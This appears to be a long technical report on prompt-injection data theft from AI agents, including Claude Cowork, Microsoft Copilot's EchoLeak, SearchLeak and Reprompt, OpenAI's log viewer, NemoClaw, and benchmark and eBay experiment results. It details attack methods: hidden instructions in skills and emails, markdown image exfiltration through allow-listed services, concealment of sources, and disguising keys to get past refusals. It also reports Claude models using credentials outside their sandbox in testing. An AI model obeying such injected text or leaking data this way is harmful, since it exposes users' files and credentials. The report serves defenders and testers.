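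After a refusal, Claude might look for another way out. Anthropic has since tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%. A rerun would have shown whether the February version of Claude stopped after the first refusal or looked for a permitted address.

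The file limit alone would have left Claude with no credentials to send, so testing both limits at once shows nothing about the network limit. Testers would also have had to add the file limit themselves, because Claude Code's sandbox blocks network connections by default but lets the agent read files.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a canary to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

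### Approval fatigue

Claude Code at first relied on its user to catch bad actions. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved 93% of these requests, which proves little by itself because most requests in ordinary work are harmless. Anthropic noticed within weeks of the launch that users were paying less attention, which is more worrying. If users approved thefts as readily as everything else, asking for approval would stop 7% of thefts.

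Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox in which commands run without asking the user for permission. This cut permission requests by 84%. But a separate process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The sandbox is therefore not fully enforced, because the model's output can help to switch it off.

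Experienced users let Claude act without asking first about twice as often as new users do, though they also interrupt it more. Interrupting prevents a leak only if the user spots the problem in time, and an upload can finish in a second.

Approval also has to come before any untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file when it started up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user says yes.

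The company has since moved many of these decisions to a classifier, in a setting called auto mode. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions. These are things Claude does that nobody asked for, so the 17% does not measure how many attacks the classifier misses. By September 2026 auto mode was the default in Claude Code, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's test report on that model.

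No form of user approval fits the February exercise well, because the attacker had already deceived the person who would be asked.

### Uploading files to the attacker's account

Cowork's designers assumed that its users could not judge a command line, so they gave it limits that don't depend on users' judgment. Its virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay in the host computer's keychain. Outgoing traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program that permits connections only to addresses on an allow-list. One of those addresses is api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's own programming interface (API), which Cowork must call to work.

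Johann Rehberger found the weakness in this arrangement in October 2025, before Cowork existed, in the default network setting for code that Claude runs in its chat application. The setting was called "Package managers only", after the tools that install software libraries, but the first entry on its list of allowed destinations was api.anthropic.com. That API accepts file uploads as well as questions for Claude. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer's account, and uploaded files go to that account. If hidden instructions supply the attacker's key, the user's files go to the attacker's account.

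Rehberger demonstrated this in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, where a hostile document made Claude save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it. One upload can hold 30 megabytes, which would take about 46 million requests with ZombieAgent's method of opening one prepared address per character.

The attack worked the first time, but Claude then refused for a while, apparently because the attacker's key was in plain view. Encoding the key did not reliably get past the refusals, but surrounding the upload with harmless code did.

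Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and an hour later the ticket was closed as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Five days later Anthropic said that closing it had been a mistake and that such leaks were in scope. Rehberger had suggested fixing the problem by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026 with the same address on its list of approved destinations. Two days later PromptArmor, the security firm that had demonstrated the Antigravity theft, published an attack on Cowork in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

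In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files. They then upload a document found online that passes for a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude, but contains hidden text in white one-point type. When the victim asks Cowork to analyse the files using the skill, Claude follows the hidden text and sends the largest file in the folder, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The proxy lets the request through because the API is on its list of approved destinations. The attacker can then open the file in their own account and ask Claude questions about it.

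The attack required no human approval. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and Willison had objected that this was unfair to people who don't program. In this case, the sign was a command that the user could read only by expanding a line in the conversation.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. In a second scenario, a developer uploads a malicious integration guide, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route. PromptArmor doesn't report how many times it ran either demonstration, so they show that data could leave this way but not how often Claude would send it.

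The attack succeeded even though every rule worked as written. The virtual machine exposed only the chosen folder, but the stolen files were in it. The user's credentials stayed in the keychain, but the attacker supplied their own key. The proxy allowed traffic to the server on the allow-list without checking the key, which determined who received the data. Willison (2026) called the attack a creative workaround.

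### The fix

TechNadu reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic acknowledged the risk soon after the disclosure and began to update the virtual machine. In its May account, Anthropic describes a second proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API. At the start of each session, Cowork gives the machine a token, a temporary key tied to the user, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it. This is close to what Rehberger proposed in October.

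The proxy also blocks request headers (settings sent along with a request) that can make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address on the caller's behalf. Such a fetch would leave from Anthropic's network, much as ShadowLeak's requests left from OpenAI's servers, so the rules in the virtual machine would not apply to it.

Anthropic could not have done the check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer, and uploads with a valid key are normal. Whether the key came from the session or from a document can be determined only inside the virtual machine. For the same reason, once a poisoned tool result has led the agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The virtual machine's isolation also keeps out companies' own security monitoring software. For now, administrators can retrieve Cowork's event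 logs afterwards but can't monitor it live.

In principle, the fix closes the demonstrated route, because files uploaded by an injected Claude now go to the user's own account. But Anthropic reports no test of the repaired proxy, and neither it nor PromptArmor has published a repeat of the attack. Anthropic concludes that custom components are the ones to distrust, since the virtual machine software and operating-system filters held up while the allow-list proxy it had written failed. That concern also applies to the fix, which is another proxy written by Anthropic.

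Anthropic also now treats an allow-list entry as permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that address, rather than as a statement that the destination is safe to connect to. When it allowed api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could reach Claude, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Similarly, allowing a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software also allows the agent to publish there.

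### The same leak through GitHub and Discord

Anthropic could fix its own API because it runs the service and knows which account each session belongs to. Companies that allow someone else's service have less control over it. The security firm Lasso showed the consequences on NemoClaw, Nvidia's ready-made setup for running the agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox called OpenShell. OpenClaw is always on, writes code and handles personal files.

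OpenShell permits an outgoing connection only if a declared rule matches the destination, the port and the program making the call, according to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (2026). NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) adds that the proxy can decrypt web requests and, for example, let an agent read from a service while stopping it from uploading. File rules keep the agent out of undeclared folders. The proxy also logs every refused connection with the reason, and testers need that record to count blocked attempts. Both documents are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own product, and neither gives test results.

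*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 23 April 2026) describes two thefts that used only connections the rules allowed. In the first, the user asks OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub project that belongs to the attacker. When OpenClaw downloads and installs the project, the installation runs a script. The script puts a file containing the user's API keys into a pull request (a proposed change) to the attacker's project, where the attacker can read it. OpenShell's default rules let the standard GitHub programs contact GitHub, so the request goes through.

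The second theft began with a software package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Its installation script set itself to run again every few minutes. The script tested which programs could reach which sites, found that it could reach the chat service Discord, and sent the latest commands from the sandbox to the attacker's Discord server. It also altered the file that holds OpenClaw's standing instructions, so the change would persist in later sessions. OpenShell's log would presumably have recorded the connections refused during testing, but not the theft itself, which the rules permitted. Pearl notes that the script could also read this log to find better routes.

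Neither theft required OpenClaw to follow an odd instruction. It installed a project's components, as a programmer would, and ordinary scripts then stole the data. OpenClaw refused to run the first script while it contained the attacker's GitHub password in readable form. After Pearl disguised the password, OpenClaw ran the script and flagged it as malicious only after the keys had been stolen. It never flagged the second script.

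"No policy was violated; the sandbox behaved exactly as configured," Pearl writes. Nvidia agreed and ruled the report outside the scope of its disclosure programme. It replied that NemoClaw uses OpenShell for such scenarios and that the sandbox is there to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl answered that the sandbox had not limited the impact of these attacks. In an interview for TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Pearl added that "behaved as configured" is a fair defence when the program inside is predictable, but not when any text it reads can change what it does.

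Lasso ran its demonstrations on an early alpha version after making four changes by hand. For example, it installed the GitHub command-line program, which the default rules mentioned but the sandbox lacked, and enabled the program that made the Discord connection work. Pearl says any normal user would make the same changes and that later versions have resolved three of the four issues. Lasso does not say how many times it ran either attack.

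Tighter rules might have stopped the first theft. Nvidia says OpenShell can let an agent read from GitHub without letting it write. That should have blocked the pull request, but Lasso did not test it. Such a rule would also stop the agent from publishing its user's own work, so many developers would probably leave write access on. The API keys were a separate weakness, because they were stored unencrypted inside the sandbox, where any script could read them. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the sandbox.

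Pearl recommends a two-stage check at the edge of the sandbox. First, software tracks which sensitive files the agent has read and blocks data derived from them if it is going to an unrecognised server. In unclear cases, a small model that sees only the user's request and the outgoing data judges whether the two match. Lasso sells protection for AI agents. Its own examples show gaps in both stages. GitHub and Discord are recognised servers, so the first stage might have let both thefts through. The second would have done little in Anthropic's February exercise, because the user's request did ask for the credentials to be sent out.

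### How often models follow injected instructions

When the attacker's destination is permitted, nothing blocks an attempted theft, so the theft rate depends almost entirely on how often the model does what the attacker wants. The best models have quickly become less likely to comply.

On a Gray Swan benchmark in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. These figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic has since stopped reporting results on it because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several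 releases, so it was no longer useful for comparing them.

Its replacement uses attacks that people devised in public competitions, with goals that include data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on it in July 2026. In response, Schneier (2026) commented in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. By September, Gray Swan's test had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5 scored 4.8%. The testers had also started routing some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24% and 53%.

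These attacks were fixed in advance. For its September system card, Anthropic also had Gray Swan run automated attackers trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Gray Swan then ran a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks.

| Test, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
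| Trained attacker, operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.18% |
| Trained attacker, coding | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger trained attacker, coding | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| The same, with a filter on incoming content | 12.80% | 18.21% |
| Browser attacks first written against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 2.09% |
| The same, with auto mode | 0% | 0% |

Without added safeguards, the share of successful attacks on Opus 5 ranges from 0.18% to over 90%, depending on the attacker and the agent's task. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker highly permissive because it trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair description of most attackers, but one who buys the same product and practises on it comes much closer to the test conditions.

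All the successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's 56.87% came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier that guards against misuse for hacking hands suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and it did so with about 64% of the requests in this test. Attacks succeeded in roughly 88% of those. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier because the classifier probably removed the requests that looked most like attacks. Users of the product get whichever model answers, so in this test a safeguard against hacking misuse made data theft easier.

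In OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models, published in August 2026, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable model, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The order was reversed in the Gray Swan benchmark results that Anthropic reported in July, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

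With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts per model in the browser test succeeded, so the true success rate for those attacks is probably below 0.3%. But the testers wrote the attacks against Opus 4.7 without auto mode, and nobody adapted them to get past it. In the coding test, where the attacker had trained on the scenarios, the filter on incoming content cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

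## Blocks that covered only part of the path: Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's log viewer

The proxy in Claude Cowork checked every outgoing request, but only for its destination. The barriers in Microsoft's Copilot assistants and OpenAI's developer tools did not cover every request, or every screen on which someone might later read the model's reply. Researchers staged all the thefts described here, and their reports describe no real attacks.

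### How displaying a reply leaks data

Chatbots usually format their replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation that represents a picture by its address. To show the picture, the browser requests it from that address, and the request sends the attacker any stolen text that a prompt-injected model has put in the address. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, points out that the attacker's server can return a single transparent pixel, so nothing looks wrong on the screen.

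The model needs no web tool for this because the browser makes the request, so limits on the agent's browsing don't help. Two forms of enforcement that do help are having the chat software delete outside links and images from the reply before showing it, and giving the web page a content security policy, which restricts the sites from which the browser may load images.

Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it had deterministically blocked data leaks through images after Johann Rehberger reported one. It also said it looks beyond each reported flaw to the general class, "including variants". Researchers have since leaked data through displayed images in two more Microsoft products.

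### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can send an employee an email, which Copilot may retrieve like any other.

The security firm Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). In January 2025, it reported a way to steal data without a click from the victim. Its head of research describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

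The victim still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many topics, such as onboarding new staff and taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Search systems of this kind usually split documents into pieces and pick those closest in meaning to the question, so each section gave the email another chance of being retrieved.

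Microsoft had placed three barriers between that email and an outside server.

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
- Copilot deleted outside links and images from its replies. Markdown has a second notation, in which the address stands on a separate line away from the link, and Microsoft's filter did not recognise it.
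- The browser refused to load images from sites missing from the page's content security policy. The list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them, a Teams service that prepares previews of web pages, would fetch any address that a caller gave it.

Even after the second barrier was bypassed, the victim would still have had to click a link. An image needed no click, but the third barrier, a policy limiting which sites images could load from, blocked it. Ravia's team first got past the policy through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Teams worked without any action by the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. Salesforce and Superhuman had the same kind of gap in their lists of allowed image sites.

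The email also told its "recipient" not to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources under its answer.

Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the work that month. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 on a ten-point severity scale, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

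Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the flaw before it affected customers and said that customers did not need to do anything. The company runs both Copilot and Teams, so it could have searched its records for requests like those used in the attack, but it did not say whether it had. Ravia repeats the assurance that no customer was affected, but writes that any organisation using Copilot had very likely been at risk, since no administrator setting would have prevented the theft.

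*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reviews the published attack and tabulates which defences would have stopped each step. According to the table, a list of permitted addresses and a strict content security policy would have closed the Teams route. The paper describes the table's ticks as results of "our tests" but states elsewhere that no experiments were run, so they are expert judgements. Copilot already had a content security policy with a list of permitted sites, and the data left through a site on that list. A stricter list would have helped only if it excluded every service that fetches addresses for other people.

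### The same product a year later

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis showed that this condition still did not hold. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a theft from the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site that contains a prompt, and Copilot runs the prompt at once. The prompt tells Copilot to find an email and put its title in an image address.

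Microsoft wrapped Copilot's replies in a code block so that the browser would show such images as text instead of loading them, but only once a reply was complete. Copilot displays its replies while it is still writing them, so the browser requested the image as soon as its address appeared, before Microsoft's code wrapped the reply.

The content security policy was in force here too, and again a Microsoft service on the list passed the request on. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, which Bing's servers then fetch. Bing's domain was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so fixing the Teams route left at least one other possible route open.

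Stealing only an email's title can do harm, because services often put login codes there. In Varonis's example, the attacker's log showed a six-digit security code, which may be enough to take over an account.

Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, its highest severity rating and fixed it on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes it as a research demonstration and notes no reports of active exploitation. Companies would have had trouble noticing an attack. Monitoring rules commonly ignore traffic to approved sites, according to trackr.live, and the only request from the victim's computer went to bing.com.

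### Reprompt: a safeguard for the first request only

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that leaked data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version, without using an image. The attack again started with a link that carried a prompt, but this time Copilot itself opened the attacker's address, much as ChatGPT's Deep Research did in ShadowLeak.

Copilot had two safeguards. It usually would not open an address without a reason, so the researchers presented the request as a puzzle about identifying a bird. It also checked the address for sensitive data and removed any it found. To test the second safeguard, the researchers had Copilot open an address containing a made-up secret phrase, and told it to make every call twice and compare the results. Copilot removed the phrase from the first call but sent it intact in the second.

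Varonis concluded that the check covered only the first web request in a conversation, and guessed that Microsoft had limited it for speed. The researchers could not tell from outside whether a program or the model did the stripping. A tester who made one request per conversation would have seen every request blocked and concluded that the safeguard worked.

One leaked request was enough to start a longer theft. The attacker's server answered each request with the next instruction, asking in turn for the time, the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about the user and a summary of the last conversation. The theft continued after the victim had closed the tab. The link revealed little about what the attacker would take, because the server sent most of the instructions later.

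The Hacker News attributes the attack to the model's inability to tell the user's instructions from those in a request. That explains why the later instructions worked, since they came from the attacker's server and were therefore indirect prompt injection. But the first prompt arrived through the user's own input box, like the pasted prompt in Anthropic's February exercise, so telling the sources apart would not have stopped it.

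Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. CyberMaterial reports that Microsoft credited the researchers and said it was continuing to strengthen its defences. The attack did not affect paying business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but SearchLeak later targeted them with the same method, placing a prompt inside a link.

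The January patch evidently left Copilot able to open addresses it had composed itself. Varonis had reported a second way to steal data from Copilot Personal in December 2025, and Microsoft did not patch it until 18 August 2026. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a link made Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail account, encode what it found and ask for a summary of a web page whose address contained the result. The published prompt contains only one request for the page. A rule like the one OpenAI had adopted for ChatGPT by September 2025, which forbids altered addresses, would have blocked both methods in this form. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used CoSnitch in a real attack.

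### Blocked in the application, loaded in the log

Companies that build on OpenAI's models send users' questions to OpenAI through its API and show the answers in their own applications. OpenAI logs these exchanges, and the companies' developers can view them on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* showed that an answer could leak data in this log viewer after the application had refused to display it.

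PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to check new customers' identities. It drew on six sources, including the customer's own documents and material from the web, and one of the web sources contained an injection. When a user asked about the customer, the model wrote an image address containing the customer's personal and financial details. A second model, which reviewed the application's answers, flagged this one. The application blocked the answer, so the image did not load and the user did not see the answer.

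Developers are likely to look at flagged answers. When a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer formatted the stored answer as Markdown, and the developer's browser fetched the image. That request sent the attacker's server the details that the application had protected.

The application's block worked as its makers intended. The log viewer would still have leaked the data if they had replaced the second model with software that strips images, a content security policy or a plain-text display, because each of those protects only the application's own screen. Stripping images may even draw attention to the answer. PromptArmor shows a cleaned-up reply from the search service Perplexity that was nearly empty, and a user might well give such a reply a thumbs-down, which would send it for review. PromptArmor did not demonstrate a leak from Perplexity.

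OpenAI's previews for testing new assistants and agents also loaded images this way, and so did the starter application it gives developers to build on. A developer could therefore leak data just by trying out an assistant on a poisoned source.

PromptArmor reported the problem through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025, supplied steps to reproduce it and answered three rounds of questions. The report was closed as "Not applicable" on 4 December. Bugcrowd had reproduced ZombieAgent within days that September, but in that attack the leak happened inside ChatGPT, where it was easier to recognise as OpenAI's problem. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said its own staff had not seen the report. It reopened the case on 22 January 2026 and indicated that a fix was under way. PromptArmor's timeline ends there and gives no date for a completed fix.

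### Copilot Cowork: messages to oneself

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works with an employee's files, email and Teams messages, using that employee's permissions. It is separate from Anthropic's Claude Cowork, where files leaked through an approved upload address. However, the version of Copilot Cowork that PromptArmor attacked ran on Claude models.

Microsoft relies on the user's consent as its last barrier where it can't detect or block an attack by other means. Its July 2025 account gave the example of Outlook, where Copilot may draft an email but the user has to send it. Microsoft also promises in its Copilot Cowork documentation that the agent will ask before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that the agent sent messages addressed to the user without asking, and that users had no setting to change this.

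The exception is unsafe even though the user is entitled to everything the agent can read. Outlook and Teams fetch outside images when the user opens a message, so a message to the user can still cause a request to the attacker's server. The approval rule was based on who would receive the message and didn't cover what the message would load.

In the demonstration, the user installs a skill found online and asks Copilot Cowork to summarize the week's work. The injection takes up five of the skill file's 81 lines and includes a claim that a service can add document previews to the summary. Copilot Cowork gets a download link for each file, puts the links in image addresses and posts the result to the user's own Teams chat. The links leak when the user opens the chat.

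Anyone who holds such a link can download the file without logging in, so an attacker needs to receive only a short address to obtain a document of any size. Limits on how much data each request can carry, which made ZombieAgent slow, give little protection when the stolen text is one of these links.

All five trials succeeded, which puts the true success rate for this setup above about 55% with 95% confidence. PromptArmor first ran the attack with Microsoft's automatic choice between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, then repeated it with Opus 4.7 alone. The stronger model leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for the documents the user had worked on. The contents of the message did not appear in the record of the agent's actions, even if the user expanded it. A user can also schedule such a summary to run every week with nobody watching.

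PromptArmor advises administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which prevents the agent from obtaining the links. But staff then can't print those files or open them in Word or Excel. The measure also leaves the image route open, so an injected agent could presumably still put passages from a document into an image's address.

Willison's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) drew attention to PromptArmor's report on 26 May 2026. PromptArmor presents the leak as a risk in the product's design rather than a bug, and published the report to warn users. The report includes no reply from Microsoft and mentions no fix. PromptArmor had separately told Microsoft about a flaw that let data leave Copilot Cowork's sandbox directly, but has not described that flaw.

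### What a test has to include

To stop this kind of leak, a block has to cover every request that the agent or its output can cause, wherever that output is later displayed and whoever reads it, including the company's own developers. Copilot and OpenAI's log viewer each had a barrier that worked only on the part of the path its makers had considered.

| Case | What the barrier covered | What a test also had to try |
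|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Links in the usual notation, and images from unlisted sites | Other notations, and listed sites that fetch addresses for a caller |
| SearchLeak | The finished reply | The reply while Copilot is still writing it |
| Reprompt | The first web request | The second and later requests |
| OpenAI's logs | The application's own screen | The log viewer and the previews |
| Copilot Cowork | Messages to other people | Messages to the user, once opened |

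A tester therefore can't count an attempt as blocked just because the application blocked it. In PromptArmor's banking tool, a tester who checked only the application's screen would have recorded a blocked attempt, but the same answer leaked the data when the developer opened the log. If an application blocks 1,000 such answers and its staff open 30 of them in a viewer that loads images, the attacker gets 30 customers' data, even though the application recorded no leaks.

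Testers can allow for this by planting a different canary in each run and leaving the receiving server on after the run ends. They can then open the stored output everywhere that staff or users might read it, including the log, the preview window and any message the agent sent. There may be many such places, as trackr.live lists command-line terminals, programming environments and ticketing systems among the tools that may fetch an address without a click.

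A company that runs one of these viewers can shorten the list by turning off image loading. When Rehberger found that Google's AI Studio, a site for trying out its models, had no content security policy, Google's immediate fix was to show image markup as plain text. A log viewer that did the same would let the developer read the whole suspicious answer, including the address, without the browser fetching the image.

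## Silent Egress: an experiment that counted attempts and blocks separately

Most of the leaks described so far come from demonstrations run once or a few times, and the companies that fixed them did not publish how many attempts their fixes stopped. *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at the online marketplace eBay, describes one of the few experiments to report both how often an agent tried to send data out and how often it was stopped, for each defence. The results favour network rules over instructions to the model, but some of the published figures cannot be right.

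### The set-up

When a user gives an assistant a link, the software may automatically fetch the page and pass its title, description and some of its text to the model. An attacker who controls the page can put instructions in any of these parts. The eBay agent had to summarise such pages. It had a tool for making web requests, and the text it worked from included a fake secret. The hostile pages told it to send the secret to another address, where the researchers' server logged whatever arrived. Everything ran on the researchers' own machines.

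The model was qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. The researchers varied three things:

- Where the instructions stood: in the body of the page, its description, its title or the text of a link.
- How the agent reached the page: directly or through a chain of redirects.
- How the secret was to travel: whole, in one request, or in four pieces over several requests.

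That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. With 30 runs of each, the experiment had 480 runs.

### What reached the server

The main measure is P(egress), the share of runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server:

P(egress) = runs with at least one request logged / all runs

The server logged a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. Redirects made almost no difference (87.5% without them and 88.8% with them). Adding up the results for direct and redirected pages gives these counts:

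| Where the instructions stood | Secret sent whole | Secret split into four |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Description | 58 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Title | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Link text | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| All | 238 of 240 | 185 of 240 |

P(egress) counts any request to the attacker's address, even one that carries nothing secret. Leak@k is the share of runs in which at least one of the first k requests contained sensitive data, even just a fragment. Leak@1 was 96.7% for whole secrets and 26.3% for split ones, or 295 of the 480 runs overall. The number of completed exfiltrations is therefore between 295 and 423. Almost all of the gap comes from split secrets.

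In about 402 of the 423 successful attacks (95%), the agent's visible answer was harmless and the data left only through the web request. A tester who read the answers but ignored the network traffic would have caught about 21 thefts.

The 120 control runs mainly rule out a fault in the test setup, such as a test program that contacts the server itself. Their clean result is not very surprising, since a harmless page presumably did not mention the server's address and the model could hardly have guessed it.

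### Nine conditions, 30 runs each

The researchers then took the simplest configuration (instructions in the body, no redirects, the secret sent whole) and added defences one at a time. For these runs they moved the attacker's server to a domain that no reasonable company would have approved.

Two defences worked on the model. One was a system prompt that told it never to follow instructions from web content. The other put tags around web content and told the model to treat everything inside them as untrusted data. The other four worked on the outgoing request:

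- The domain allow-list permitted four named domains and nothing else.
- "Redirect detection" blocked bare numerical addresses, certain domain endings that the researchers considered suspicious, and any address whose path contained a word such as "steal" or "collect".
- The keyword filter blocked addresses containing words such as "password" or "secret".
- The entropy check blocked long values that looked random, as passwords and API keys usually do.

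The study gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs out of 30:

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Blocked | Reached the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| System prompt | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Tags | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| System prompt and tags | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Domain allow-list | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Redirect detection | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy check | 0 | none to block | 0 |
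| All of them | 0 | none to block | 0 |

The outcome formula multiplies the attempt rate by the share of attempts not blocked. This gives 0.667 × (1 − 0) = 0.667 for the system prompt and 1.000 × (1 − 1) = 0 for the allow-list.

The system prompt only reduced how many requests the model issued. It blocked none of them, so every request the model issued sent the data out. The 66.7% leak rate is therefore specific to this model and this page, and a better-worded page or a different model could change it. If a user opened two such pages and the outcomes were independent, the attacker would get the secret 89% of the time.

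A warning like this could also make the model refuse useful work, but the eBay researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks each defence disrupted.

With the allow-list, the model tried to leak the secret in all 30 runs, as it had with no defence, and the list stopped it every time. A more persuasive page would not have helped the attacker, because the model already tried to leak the secret in every run. The test was easy, since a list that allows only four domains should block any other unless its code is broken. But the 30 attempts show that the code worked and that the result didn't depend on the model's caution.

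### What a zero in 30 runs allows

Blocking all 30 attempts does not prove that the barrier always works. A barrier that let through one attempt in 20 would still block all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21).

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The textbook version takes the observed rate and adds a margin on either side, calculated from p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. When p is zero, the margin is zero too, so the formula suggests complete certainty after even a single run. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that it behaves erratically much more widely than textbooks admit. For small samples they recommended two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval:

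limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence z is 1.96, so z² is 3.84. If there were no leaks, p is 0, and the square root reduces to z/2n. The lower limit is then 0 and the upper limit simplifies to

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

For 30 runs this is 3.84 / 33.84, or 11.4%, so zero leaks in 30 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 11%. The 120 clean control runs give an upper limit of 3.1%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 381 runs without a leak, and getting it below 0.1% takes 3,838.

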